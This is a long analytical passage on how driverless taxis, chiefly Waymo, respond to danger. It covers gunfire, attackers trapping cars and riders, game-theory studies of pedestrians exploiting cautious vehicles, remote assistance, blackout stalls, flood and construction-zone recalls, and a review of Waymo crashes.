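In November, a rider in San Francisco found a loaded handgun on the back seat of a Waymo and told the company's support staff. Paoletto (2026), in *Waymo Passenger Finds Loaded Handgun Riding Shotgun In Autonomous Taxi*, reports that a support specialist spoke to him, then called 911 and told the operator that the rider was a firearms instructor, had unloaded the gun and had done nothing wrong. Those details probably made his encounter with the police safer.

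The cabin is far easier to monitor than a road because it is small, the cameras are close, and staff may have minutes to look at the pictures. Even so, somebody mistook a toy for a firearm, which led the police to treat the stop as high-risk, and nobody seems to have spotted the handgun before the rider did. It isn't clear from these accounts how much of the detection was done by software and how much by staff.

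Stopping and calling the police is a reasonable response when the weapon is inside the car, but stopping could be dangerous if someone outside is shooting at the car.

### Carry on, speed away, change lane or stop

Protective-driving instructors, who train chauffeurs for people at risk of attack, generally teach drivers to leave the danger area. Puryear's husband gave her much the same advice. The table below shows how far a car travelling at 65 mph would get in the ten seconds after a shot from beside the road if it took half a second to respond.

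| Response | Distance after 10 seconds |
|---|---|
| Carry on at 65 mph | 290 m |
| Speed up gradually to 80 mph | 340 m |
| Brake firmly to a stop | 75 m |

Speeding away takes the car only about 50 metres farther than carrying on, and the car would probably have to break the speed limit. Stopping leaves the riders 75 metres down the road for as long as the shooting lasts. If the car still works, carrying on has most of the benefit of speeding away. A car that failed to recognise the shot would also carry on.

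Drivers normally have a legal duty to stop after a collision, and many ordinary cars brake automatically after a serious one to prevent a second. An automated driving system that loses a sensor or a tyre may also stop the car, putting it in what is called a minimal risk condition. Stopping is sensible after a breakdown, but it could leave the car in front of a gunman. This is an inference from how such systems generally treat faults, since no account of the Santa Monica shooting shows what the software did.

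A better rule might be to keep going until the car is clear of the danger, if it can still steer and brake, and then stop somewhere safe. Puryear's extra mile took about 45 seconds at 80 mph. Waiting much longer could be dangerous for a rider who is losing blood, and stopping can let other drivers help. Booth got first aid within moments because another driver had stopped. In Missouri in 2020, after gunfire disabled a vehicle with three people in it, two truck drivers parked around it as a shield, according to the Missouri State Highway Patrol's *Suspect Arrested After Interstate Shooting In Montgomery County* (2020).

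A driverless taxi may have an advantage over a car with a human driver after an object hits it. The family in Virginia had to pull over because the impact had destroyed their windscreen. A taxi whose main sensors are on the outside could still detect the road and take its riders well past the bridge before stopping. Changing lanes would do little once the object was falling, but it might help if the car detected a second person on the next bridge.

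If the gunman is in another car, slowing down may be better than speeding away. A sergeant from the Ohio State Highway Patrol told WKYC that drivers caught up in road rage should slow down and create distance. But WHIO reported that an Ohio driver, whom a man was shooting at from another vehicle, told reporters he tried to keep the gunman from getting in front because the gunman might then force him to stop and keep shooting. An automated car would normally make room for a vehicle moving into its lane. The right response therefore depends on where the shots come from, which the car may not be able to work out.

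A car stopped at an intersection, like the one in Santa Monica, has to accelerate from a standstill. At 3 metres per second squared, it would be 6 metres away after two seconds and nearly 40 after five. But it might have to run a red light, and the intersection might not be clear.

Several inventors have proposed escape modes for such cases. Kahn (2021), in *Vehicle with escape feature using synthesized vehicle view*, describes one that a passenger or operator would normally start. The car then doesn't have to detect the danger itself, and a rider who has just argued with someone knows more about that danger than the car does. A related patent, *Vehicle with autonomous feature override for theft prevention*, includes a step that switches off the car's collision avoidance. This could make escape easier, but it would put bystanders at risk whenever a rider mistook a firework for a gun.

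Aragon Research's *When Robotaxis Get Attacked* argues for a "Danger Escape Mode" that would start when the car's sensors detect signs of danger, such as thrown objects. The car could break minor traffic rules to get away but would still put pedestrians' safety first. This would be safer than switching off collision avoidance, but it depends on the detection that seems to have failed on 4 July. A more modest option would let riders tell the car "don't stop here" while collision avoidance stays on. This would help when the road ahead is clear and do little harm in a false alarm.

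An operator can also protect cars that haven't yet reached the danger. In Virginia, a rock from the same area reportedly hit another vehicle behind the family's. In Kentucky, the authorities closed almost 20 miles of the interstate while they searched for the gunman. A taxi company could keep its other cars away within moments of a credible report, without waiting for an official closure. For now, Waymo's riders are less exposed to attacks on fast roads because the company suspended freeway rides in November 2026, after California banned its driverless cars from freeways for driving into construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

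## Why can people trap a driverless car and its riders?

A driverless car can easily detect a person standing against its front bumper, and it stays still because moving could injure them. Waymo's software keeps the car still while anyone is very close, whether or not they mean harm, and the company's staff won't order it to move. This rule usually protects people, such as a pedestrian squeezing past the bonnet or a child fetching a ball, but it also lets a hostile person trap the car and its riders for as long as that person stays beside it.

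Waymo started testing vans in Chandler, Arizona, in 2017. Safe Home Alabama's *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars* counts nearly two dozen attacks there in about two years. Fortune (2024) reported that a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown destroyed a Waymo during Lunar New Year celebrations. People burned five more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. The fires harmed no passengers, according to NBC News' *Why Waymo cars became sitting ducks during the L.A. protests*, but a car under attack stays just as still when it has riders inside.

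### Six minutes in January, ten in May

In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other people were riding home in a Waymo in San Francisco when a man crossed the street in front of the car, turned back and began screaming at them. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and yelled that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. According to Griffith's report in The New York Times, the riders called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo's support staff said they would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that the riders would be fine with the doors locked.

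The man tried the doors, so getting out and running did not seem safe. After about six minutes, bystanders had begun to cheer him on, which distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to drive off. The police arrived shortly afterwards, and their report supported Fulop's account. Waymo's spokesperson said staff had stayed on the phone throughout, and called the attack a "rare occurrence".

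Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat of a Waymo on 9 May 2026 when two men stopped it at Pierce and Lombard streets, also in San Francisco. One of them grabbed the bumper, and the car stayed still while they climbed on it and smashed its windows, according to AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Remained Immobilized While Vandals Smashed Vehicle with Passenger Inside* (2026). Remote support declined Watson's request to move the car. The attack lasted about ten minutes, and the men shattered the windscreen in front of Watson, who had no way to sound the horn, according to Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026). Watson reported a possible cut from the glass, later sought therapy, and said he had feared that the men would kill him.

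Both accounts of Watson's case rely on one newspaper story, based largely on what he told the San Francisco Chronicle, so his case has less independent support than Fulop's. But it is more worrying, because locked doors protect riders only while the windows hold. Fulop thought his attacker would eventually have broken through by hammering on one window instead of alternating between them.

### When the car always stops

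Suppose that someone would gain a benefit *b* from blocking a car. Let *p* be the chance that the car does not stop and *c* the cost to that person of being hit. Blocking the car is worthwhile if

*b* > *p c*

If being hit is as bad as losing $1 million, and one human driver in 10,000 would fail to stop, the expected cost of stepping out is $100. Few people would take that risk for a prank. If pedestrians know the car will always stop, the expected cost is zero, so even a very small benefit, such as amusement, is enough reason to step out.

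The inequality summarizes an argument in Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), which uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. He started with chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), his summary of the research, he explains that pedestrians usually give way even when they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. When he replaced the human driver in his model with a self-driving car, the pedestrian crossed first, according to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*. The risk that a human driver will make a mistake therefore partly protects that driver from being blocked.

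A driverless car can't keep people from blocking its path just by threatening to keep going. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models a crossing in which the pedestrian moves first and the car then brakes or continues. The game can be solved backwards, starting with the car's choice. Once someone is in the road, braking delays the car by a few seconds, while continuing could kill them, so a cautious car brakes. The pedestrian can work this out in advance and step out. A threat would deter them only if the car's makers had committed it to sometimes driving on.

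Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, calculated how two players would behave if neither were certain to yield. In their model, Sequential Chicken, a car and a pedestrian approach the same point along lines of squares. Each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move one square or two. If the car is *y* squares from the point and the pedestrian *x*, the value of the game, *v*(*y*, *x*), depends on the four positions that could come next:

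| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | *v*(*y*−1, *x*−1) | *v*(*y*−1, *x*−2) |
| Car fast | *v*(*y*−2, *x*−1) | *v*(*y*−2, *x*−2) |

The calculation works backwards from the end, where a collision is very bad for both players and a delay loses them a little time. Each player's best strategy is to choose at random whether to slow down, with slowing down becoming more likely as they get closer. Fox and colleagues found that if the players can signal only by their positions, the best strategies must leave some chance of a collision, though it can be tiny. If pushing ahead saves a pedestrian two seconds and being hit is as bad as losing a million seconds, a chance *p* of just over two in a million is enough to deter them.

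A company could hardly ask a regulator to approve a car programmed to hit people, even that rarely. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, discuss using smaller but more frequent penalties instead, such as driving uncomfortably close to the pedestrian. This might work on someone in a hurry to cross, but it would have little effect on a man who is already punching the windows.

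Pedestrians who cross in front of a car want to get to the other side, and the car can move once they have gone. Fulop's attacker stayed, and the car's caution gave him no reason to leave once he had stopped it. He was probably too angry to weigh the pros and cons, so the theory better explains why a bored passer-by might try blocking a car than why someone flies into a rage at it.

### What people do in experiments

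*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people exploit a cautious car in an online game. Each participant steered a car towards a one-lane bridge while a self-driving car approached from the other end. The car that started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. If a participant drove onto the bridge out of turn, the self-driving car reversed to let them through.

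For 18 participants, the car always behaved this way. For another 37, it honked when someone forced it back and retaliated in the next round by driving onto the bridge and blocking it for about 18 seconds. The software calculated which strategy would give the car the best result while limiting the human's reward to two cents. About 15% of participants never pushed in. Among the rest, most who faced retaliation stopped after a few rounds, while those with the purely cautious car kept pushing in. In the group with the cautious car, 32% called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the other group.

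The experiment shows that people will exploit a car's caution for a few cents, even when they think it unfair. Its remedy, punishing them by blocking the road, wouldn't work as well on the street, because a passer-by may never meet the same taxi again and someone trying to trap the car wants it to stay still. The stakes in the experiment were also only pennies and a delay on a screen.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes the first test of Sequential Chicken with a real automated vehicle. Researchers had previously tried the game in board games and virtual reality. Each of 27 volunteers crossed in front of a small one-person vehicle 20 times. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to take small steps along a row of tiles to slow them down too. When the two were on course to meet, the software used the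 game to choose between full and half speed. A researcher on board held down a handle and could stop the vehicle by letting go.

The pedestrian went first in 57% of the recorded conflicts, and the vehicle in 43%. Pedestrians became more likely to give way as they got closer, much as the model predicts. But the model fit the data best when it treated a collision as no worse than losing three seconds. Under the inequality, a person who could save one second would then push ahead unless the chance of contact was above a third. People would not accept that much risk of a serious injury, but the volunteers knew that the vehicle was slow and that someone would stop it. The figure may also partly reflect discomfort at having the vehicle close by.

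The researcher had to make three emergency stops. The volunteers involved said afterwards that they had been testing the person with the handle, and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. This behaviour is close to what Millard-Ball predicted, though there were only three incidents in 540 crossings.

One robotaxi user interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) similarly said that the car "doesn't dare to compete for lanes", so other cars cut in front of it. None of these studies included anyone who wanted to trap a rider, so they are better evidence about people pushing in front of driverless cars than about attacks.

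### Creeping, reversing and escaping

The mildest remedy is to let the car creep forward. Human drivers do this in crowds, and most people step aside. According to SFist, Waymo's software has become somewhat more assertive over the years but is still very cautious near crosswalks. Even at walking pace, though, a 2.2-tonne car could crush a foot or run over someone who had fallen, because each wheel carries about half a tonne. Creeping also works only on people who are willing to move, and a man holding the bumper might take it as a challenge.

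A driverless car can reverse away from someone in front, and its sensors can check the road behind. Reversing might have helped Watson, who saw an empty road before the attack, unless the second man was behind the car. It would not have helped Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author, because five men on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles. A runner or an e-bike can also overtake a car reversing at 10 mph, and in traffic there may be no room to reverse.

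An escape mode would go further and let the car break its usual rules to get away. Kahn's patent and Aragon Research's proposal differ over who would start it and how much protection bystanders would keep. The central difficulty, which SFist raises, is whether the car should drive off even if it might hit the attacker or a pedestrian.

Suppose driving off would kill or seriously injure someone outside with probability *r*, and staying would do the same to each of *n* riders with probability *h*. If every life counts equally, the car should leave only when *n h* > *r*. Neither Fulop nor Watson reported a serious physical injury, which suggests that *h* may often be low, but two cases can't establish that. The riders also couldn't know how their attacks would end. Many people would give the attacker's safety less weight because he created the danger. That argument doesn't apply to bystanders,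 and the car may not be able to tell them from attackers.

Whether the car can get away safely depends largely on where the person is standing. If he is at a side window and the road ahead is clear, the car could pull away slowly, steer slightly away from him and stop if he fell or got caught on a door handle. Fulop's attacker moved between windows, so the car may have had a chance to do this before he left. Allowing a smaller safety margin for people beside the car would risk bruising some toes and occasionally driving off while a pedestrian was asking a question. That seems better than either staying for six minutes or driving at someone. It would not help when a person is directly in front of the car.

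### Letting a rider or a remote driver take over

Waymo's software doesn't let riders climb into the driver's seat and take control. If it did, Fulop's group could have driven off as soon as they saw a gap. But many people take a taxi because they have been drinking or can't drive, and a frightened rider at the wheel could hit someone. Letting riders drive would also make the cars easier to steal. In 2025 a man in downtown Los Angeles allegedly tried to get behind the wheel of a Waymo and drive away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders who had 'ghost gun'* (2026).

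Riders could have some control without driving. A horn button would have given Watson something to do, and another button could tell the car to leave at the first safe gap instead of waiting for the usual clearance. Some riders would press them for fun, so the car would still have to check for people in its path.

Remote driving would go beyond remote assistance by letting a trained person who wasn't under attack decide when to move the car. It would also need a fast, reliable connection and enough camera coverage to show someone crouching by a wheel. Even with full control, a remote driver would face the same difficulty as the software if a man was standing in front of the bumper, but could judge from the cameras that he was attacking the car and choose a moment to drive away when he had stepped aside.

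### Alarms, cameras and the police

If *p* has to stay at zero, a company can still try to make blocking costly in another way. Let *q* be the chance of being caught and *s* the cost of the punishment. The inequality then becomes

*b* > *p c* + *q s*

An alarm, good recordings and a quick police response all raise *q* without risking anyone's life. They have to work fast, because Sorman-Nilsson's attackers left after about five minutes and Fulop's after six, before the police arrived. The car could save time by alerting staff as soon as someone hit a window repeatedly, and by sending the police its location and live pictures.

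Waymo already contacts the police about its own riders, as it did over the toy guns in July 2026 and the rifle in September. To report people outside the car as well, it would have to watch the street more closely, and NPR has reported privacy concerns about the monitoring Waymo already does. False alarms are another problem. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who woke in a robotaxi to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking whether he was all right. If firefighters are sent to sleeping riders too often, they may be slower to reach a rider who is under attack.

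A loud alarm could frighten off a lone attacker, but it could also draw an audience. The crowd around Fulop's car cheered the attacker. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) reports that in another incident in San Francisco, people cheered a man who jumped off a Waymo in the Marina District, and that three of the cars were stalled at one point.

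Cameras deter attackers less than they appear to. When Watson asked for footage of the attack on him, Waymo refused, saying he had not given a proper legal justification. The police classed the attack as malicious mischief and, according to Barmann, could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo wanted to press charges. In a separate case, a burglar fled in a Waymo, and police filed a warrant three months later. By then, Jacobs reports in *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car*, the company no longer had the interior video and had blurred the faces in the exterior footage. Waymo has good privacy reasons for blurring and deleting video, but it could automatically preserve the original whenever a rider reports an attack.

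Even arrest doesn't deter everyone. The San Francisco District Attorney charged one man over several attacks on Waymos in July and August 2025, two of them less than half an hour apart. The complaint alleges that he was already on release in other felony cases, one of which also involved damage to a Waymo.

A company can also keep its cars out of areas where it expects trouble. After the fires in Los Angeles, Waymo stopped serving parts of that city and of San Francisco. Some people online compared this to "redlining", the old practice of denying home loans to predominantly Black neighbourhoods. NBC News found that Uber and Lyft were still taking passengers to the Mission District when Waymo restricted its service there. Avoiding an area may be sensible during a riot, but Waymo could not have predicted from a map that a man would attack Fulop's car.

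### Safer without a driver?

Some riders who have been through this still prefer a car with no driver. Sorman-Nilsson said he felt safe while the five men banged on his windows and demanded that he open up. A human driver might have panicked and made things worse, or made him hand over his wallet. He also found it reassuring that the car's cameras were recording the men.

In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo carrying Amina Green in San Francisco, and one of them asked for her phone number. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes her yelling at them to move. She later said she had felt like "a sitting duck", but she still thought Waymo was safer than ride-hailing services, where some drivers had watched videos while driving or made her uncomfortable.

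Green and Fulop were judging different dangers. Green was comparing the risk from a stranger outside the car with the risk from a stranger driving it, and a driverless taxi removes the second. Fulop was thinking about an attack already under way, when a driver might have driven him away. He stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, so even 100 such attacks a year would be one in every 150,000 trips. A rider could reasonably accept that risk and still want the car to respond better.

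Waymo does not appear to have changed its announced policy on attacks since Watson's July 2026 story. *Waymo's Latest Play To Win Over Humans To Driverless Taxis* (Chemello, 2026) describes a November 2026 advertising campaign based on the idea that women will feel safer without a driver. Chemello, who is a woman, wrote that the campaign made her a little queasy. The campaign may be right about harassment by drivers, but that doesn't address Fulop's complaint.

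## When is stopping the wrong response?

Makers program driverless cars to respond to most kinds of trouble by stopping when in doubt, so a car may stay put even while a man punches its windows. A stationary car can't run anyone over, and stopping gives staff time to look at the problem. Whether stopping makes anyone safer depends on where the car stops, how long it stays there and who else needs the road.

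### From a fault to a standstill

A fallback can begin when a sensor fails, when the software finds no safe path, or when the car hits something, reaches the edge of its operational design domain or loses its connection to staff. The system must then bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Ideally the car pulls over into a parking space or onto a shoulder. If it can't get that far, it may stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. Stopping in the lane takes a few seconds, but pulling over can take a minute or more, and the car has to drive all that time with whatever problem set off the fallback.

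Companies say they design their vehicles to pull over. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the US senator Edward Markey that if staff don't answer a truck's request, the truck will make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway. Zoox told him its taxis can pull over without a connection. In its own letter, Waymo wrote that its cars pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not staff have confirmed it. It added that a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

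The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard that a stop must meet. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a live lane to wait for staff, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4. The label matters because Level 3 assumes that somebody in the car can take over, and a driverless taxi has nobody who can.

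### What staff can do from a distance

A car that cannot determine how to proceed often contacts remote assistance before it stops trying. An assistant handles the request, then returns to a pool to wait for the next one. The car's software checks the assistant's suggestions and can reject them. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves most of its requests before anyone answers. A separate team in the United States handles collisions, the police and towing.

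Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide on 17 February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines. A signal typically takes 0.15 seconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and 0.25 seconds if the centre is abroad. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the assistant needs to look at the scene, but Waymo has not published a more exact figure or its slowest times. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies he wrote to refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Without these figures, outsiders can't judge whether 70 assistants are enough.

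The companies differ over whether staff may move a car:

| Company | What staff may do | Can they move the car themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | No |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | Only at 2 mph, to get a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road |
| Tesla | Change the path, nudge the car forwards or backwards | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

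Waymo said in February that it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training.

All the companies also say that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because the NTSB found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. The software can use its sensors to check a suggested path for obstacles, but it is less able to check a person's explanation of a scene that it couldn't reliably interpret itself.

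### Stopped in a live lane

On a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Understanding AI reports that over the next 2 minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles came off the ramp and drove around it. Then a Honda SUV tried to do the same and, without touching the Waymo, collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck lost control, broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

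Even on a dry road, a driver who didn't notice the Waymo until the end of the ramp and took 1.5 seconds to start braking could have stopped within 30 metres only if they were going 28 mph or less. The chance of a crash also grows the longer a car stays stopped, so a stop that is acceptable at first may become unacceptable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each vehicle that has to get around the car has a one in 1,000 chance of crashing, and that ten come past every minute. The chance of at least one crash is then about 2% after two minutes and 36% after 45.

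In March 2026, a rider in Miami wrote on Reddit that their Waymo had stopped for 45 minutes diagonally across a highway on-ramp. The car had reached the edge of its service area because of construction and braked abruptly. Several cars had to swerve around it before a tow truck arrived, but none crashed.

In both cases the car stopped at the limit of where its makers had approved it to drive. On US 101, continuing to the next exit would probably have been safer. Waymo was already testing other cars on freeways at the time, so this kind of road was not entirely new to its software. The 2 mph tool would not have helped, because there was no shoulder to move onto. A company could instead program a car that reaches its limit to leave the road at the next safe opportunity, slowing down if necessary, and to stop in the lane only if it can no longer drive.

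### A person under the wheels

In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cars are normally expected to pull over after a collision in traffic, but doing so was a mistake here because the software did not account for where she was.

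In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager opened the door of a Waymo travelling at 35 mph and got out. The car braked hard but ran over his right foot at 4 mph and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Emergency crews lifted the car off him, and his foot was not broken.

Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after a crash because of what happened at Cruise. This is a plausible guess. It also argues that the car definitely should not have stayed on the teenager's foot for so long, which is less obvious. Rolling the car the wrong way could have injured him further, and the crews who came chose to lift it. But if someone could see which way was clear, moving the wheel a few centimetres might have freed him much sooner.

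No fixed rule works for both cases, because a car that always pulls over after a collision will sometimes drag someone, and one that never moves will sometimes stay on top of someone. The software has to find out whether anyone is under the car and which wheel they are near, but most of its sensors face outwards, which leaves a blind area under the car. KitKat, the cat that a Waymo killed in San Francisco, was in that area. Staff could ask the riders or a bystander to look, but they would then need a way to move the car slowly over a very short distance, much like the nudge that Tesla's staff can use.

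### In the way of an ambulance

In March 2026, a Waymo on its way to collect a rider blocked an ambulance heading for a mass shooting in the centre of Austin, Texas. The car had stopped sideways across the road during a U-turn, and the ambulance looked for another route. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, an officer spoke to the company through the car's speakers, and the car drove off at least a minute later. Axios' later *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* adds that the officer scanned a QR code on the car to reach Waymo, switched off the automated driving and drove the car into a parking garage. The ambulance service said the delay was brief and had no significant effect on patient care.

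A human taxi driver halfway through a U-turn could also have blocked the street, but would probably have cleared it within seconds of hearing the siren. The Waymo also took up an officer's time at the scene of a mass shooting. By then, Austin had received complaints about 172 Waymo incidents since July 2024, about a third of them safety issues, and that count leaves out any that nobody reported to the city.

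Driverless cars have interfered with emergency responses by moving as well as by stopping. City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) cites about 50 written reports of such incidents from the fire department that year, up to early August. Some cars had blocked crews on their way to an emergency or in front of a fire station. Others had driven into a fire scene, or had touched or nearly touched firefighters or their equipment. A car that can't classify a scene should stop before it reaches a fire hose but keep moving if it is in front of a fire station's doors, and software that detects only that failure can't distinguish the two situations.

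### Hundreds of cars waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. From about 5 p.m., however, requests came in much faster than usual and staff took longer to answer.

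The effect of such a surge is easy to estimate. Suppose that *N* cars share *c* assistants, each answer takes *s* seconds of an assistant's time, and a car drives for *D* seconds between requests. When every assistant is busy, they give *c*/*s* answers a second between them, so each car gets one every *N s*/*c* seconds. It spends *D* of those seconds driving and the rest standing still:

*waiting time* = *N s*/*c* − *D*

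If each answer took 20 seconds and each car made one request per minute of driving, 70 assistants could keep up with 280 cars. With 829 cars, the average car would stand still for nearly three minutes at a time. Of these figures, only the 829 cars comes from the power cut, and those cars were not all out at once. The figure of 70 is from February and counts assistants who also serve other cities. But the calculation shows how a system that copes with small power cuts can fail in a large one.

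Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on. Waymo said some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing stops with cars. Its count of 63 cars that people had to retrieve fits Waymo's percentage.

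The stopped cars got in the way of emergency crews. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service nine minutes later. SFCTA reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

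In its letter to Markey, Waymo described remote assistance as an extra safeguard and said that a car keeps making its own decisions while it waits. But it told the commission that a car unsure about a dark signal waits until staff answer. The letter may be accurate for a typical request, but it is hard to reconcile with the evening of 20 December, when cars unsure about a dark signal could not move without confirmation. Waymo says it introduced these confirmation checks out of caution when its service was small. It has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations.

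Smith adds that a poor system for sorting requests can make delays keep growing, and that some of the stopped taxis were blocking one another, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Smith also notes that if the power cut had disabled the mobile networks too, no car could have received an answer.

Marking a blackout doesn't help in a traffic jam. On 4 July 2026, Waymos came to a standstill around San Francisco's fireworks show. Lurie wrote that they had blocked key streets and brought traffic to a halt, Barmann reports. More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED (2026). KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that tow trucks removed several whose batteries had died in the traffic. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion. Traffic would have been heavy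 without any robotaxis, so it's hard to say how much of the delay they caused. But a car with nobody in it can't join in when people in a jam wave each other through, back up or agree to briefly use the wrong side of the road.

The worst stop of this kind may have happened in Wuhan, China, in early April 2026. Apollo Go robotaxis appeared to shut down all over the city, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. The Chinese government does not publish crash data for robotaxis, so little more is known.

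### Driving on when the car should have stopped

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio, Texas. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car but kept driving, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt.

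The perception system had worked, but responding to doubt by slowing down was a mistake. Slowing is sensible when a shape may be a deer, but deep water is just as impassable at 20 mph. In May, Waymo recalled the software of 3,791 cars. Its interim remedy used weather rules and map changes to keep cars off faster roads that were likely to flood. The company was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report.

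Waymo recalled the software of 3,871 cars in June because the cars could drive into freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. If it was avoiding another hazard, it may have treated a gap between cones as a way around it.

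Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo on Highway 101 when it tried to change lanes, then drove through the cones of a construction zone and sped up. *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (Johns, 2026) reports his account of a highway patrol car chasing them while someone shouted "Stop Waymo". The car left the construction zone and took an exit into a residential area. A human driver who heard the shout would have known immediately that something was wrong. Stopping abruptly among the workers might not have been the best response, but speeding up was clearly worse.

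The June update makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and improves its response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo restricted its freeway driving after the events in May and began to resume it on 25 June.

A car can also stop correctly but start again too soon. An earlier recall, in December 2025, concerned Waymos that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

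### The 78 crashes

Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that had caused an injury or set off an airbag, using reports Waymo had sent to NHTSA up to mid-March 2026. It concluded that when the cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. Of the 78 crashes, 48 were rear-end crashes. In 12 others, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in 12 more, someone ran into a moving Waymo. Nothing hit the Waymo in two crashes, including the one on US 101.

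That left four in which fault was mixed or unclear. One involved the teenager in Scottsdale, and another involved the Waymo that braked for a dog in Phoenix. In the third, in Palo Alto, a Waymo turning right stopped in a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist, who was crossing against a red light and rode into its side. The cyclist might have passed safely behind the car if it had kept moving. The fourth, in which a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, was the only one where the car may not have been cautious enough.

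The review is careful, but Waymo wrote the descriptions it relies on, and its conclusion about the cars' mistakes is based on a handful of crashes. A bigger limitation is that it includes only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, so it misses cars that drive into a closed lane without hitting anything or delay an ambulance. The flood and construction-zone events also happened after the review ended. The review is good evidence that when a Waymo contributes to a serious crash, it has usually stopped in a bad place or for too long. It can't show that stopping too readily is the cars' most common fault, and it doesn't count the crashes that cautious stops prevented.

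### What a fallback would need to know

A car could have much of the information it needs to choose where to stop before anything goes wrong. A map can mark shoulders, side streets, fire station doors and stretches of freeway where a stop would be dangerous, and the software can keep track of the nearest good place to stop as the car moves. Smith suggested a useful test, "would a taxi stop here?", when Understanding AI asked him about a Waymo that had stopped in a no-stopping zone.

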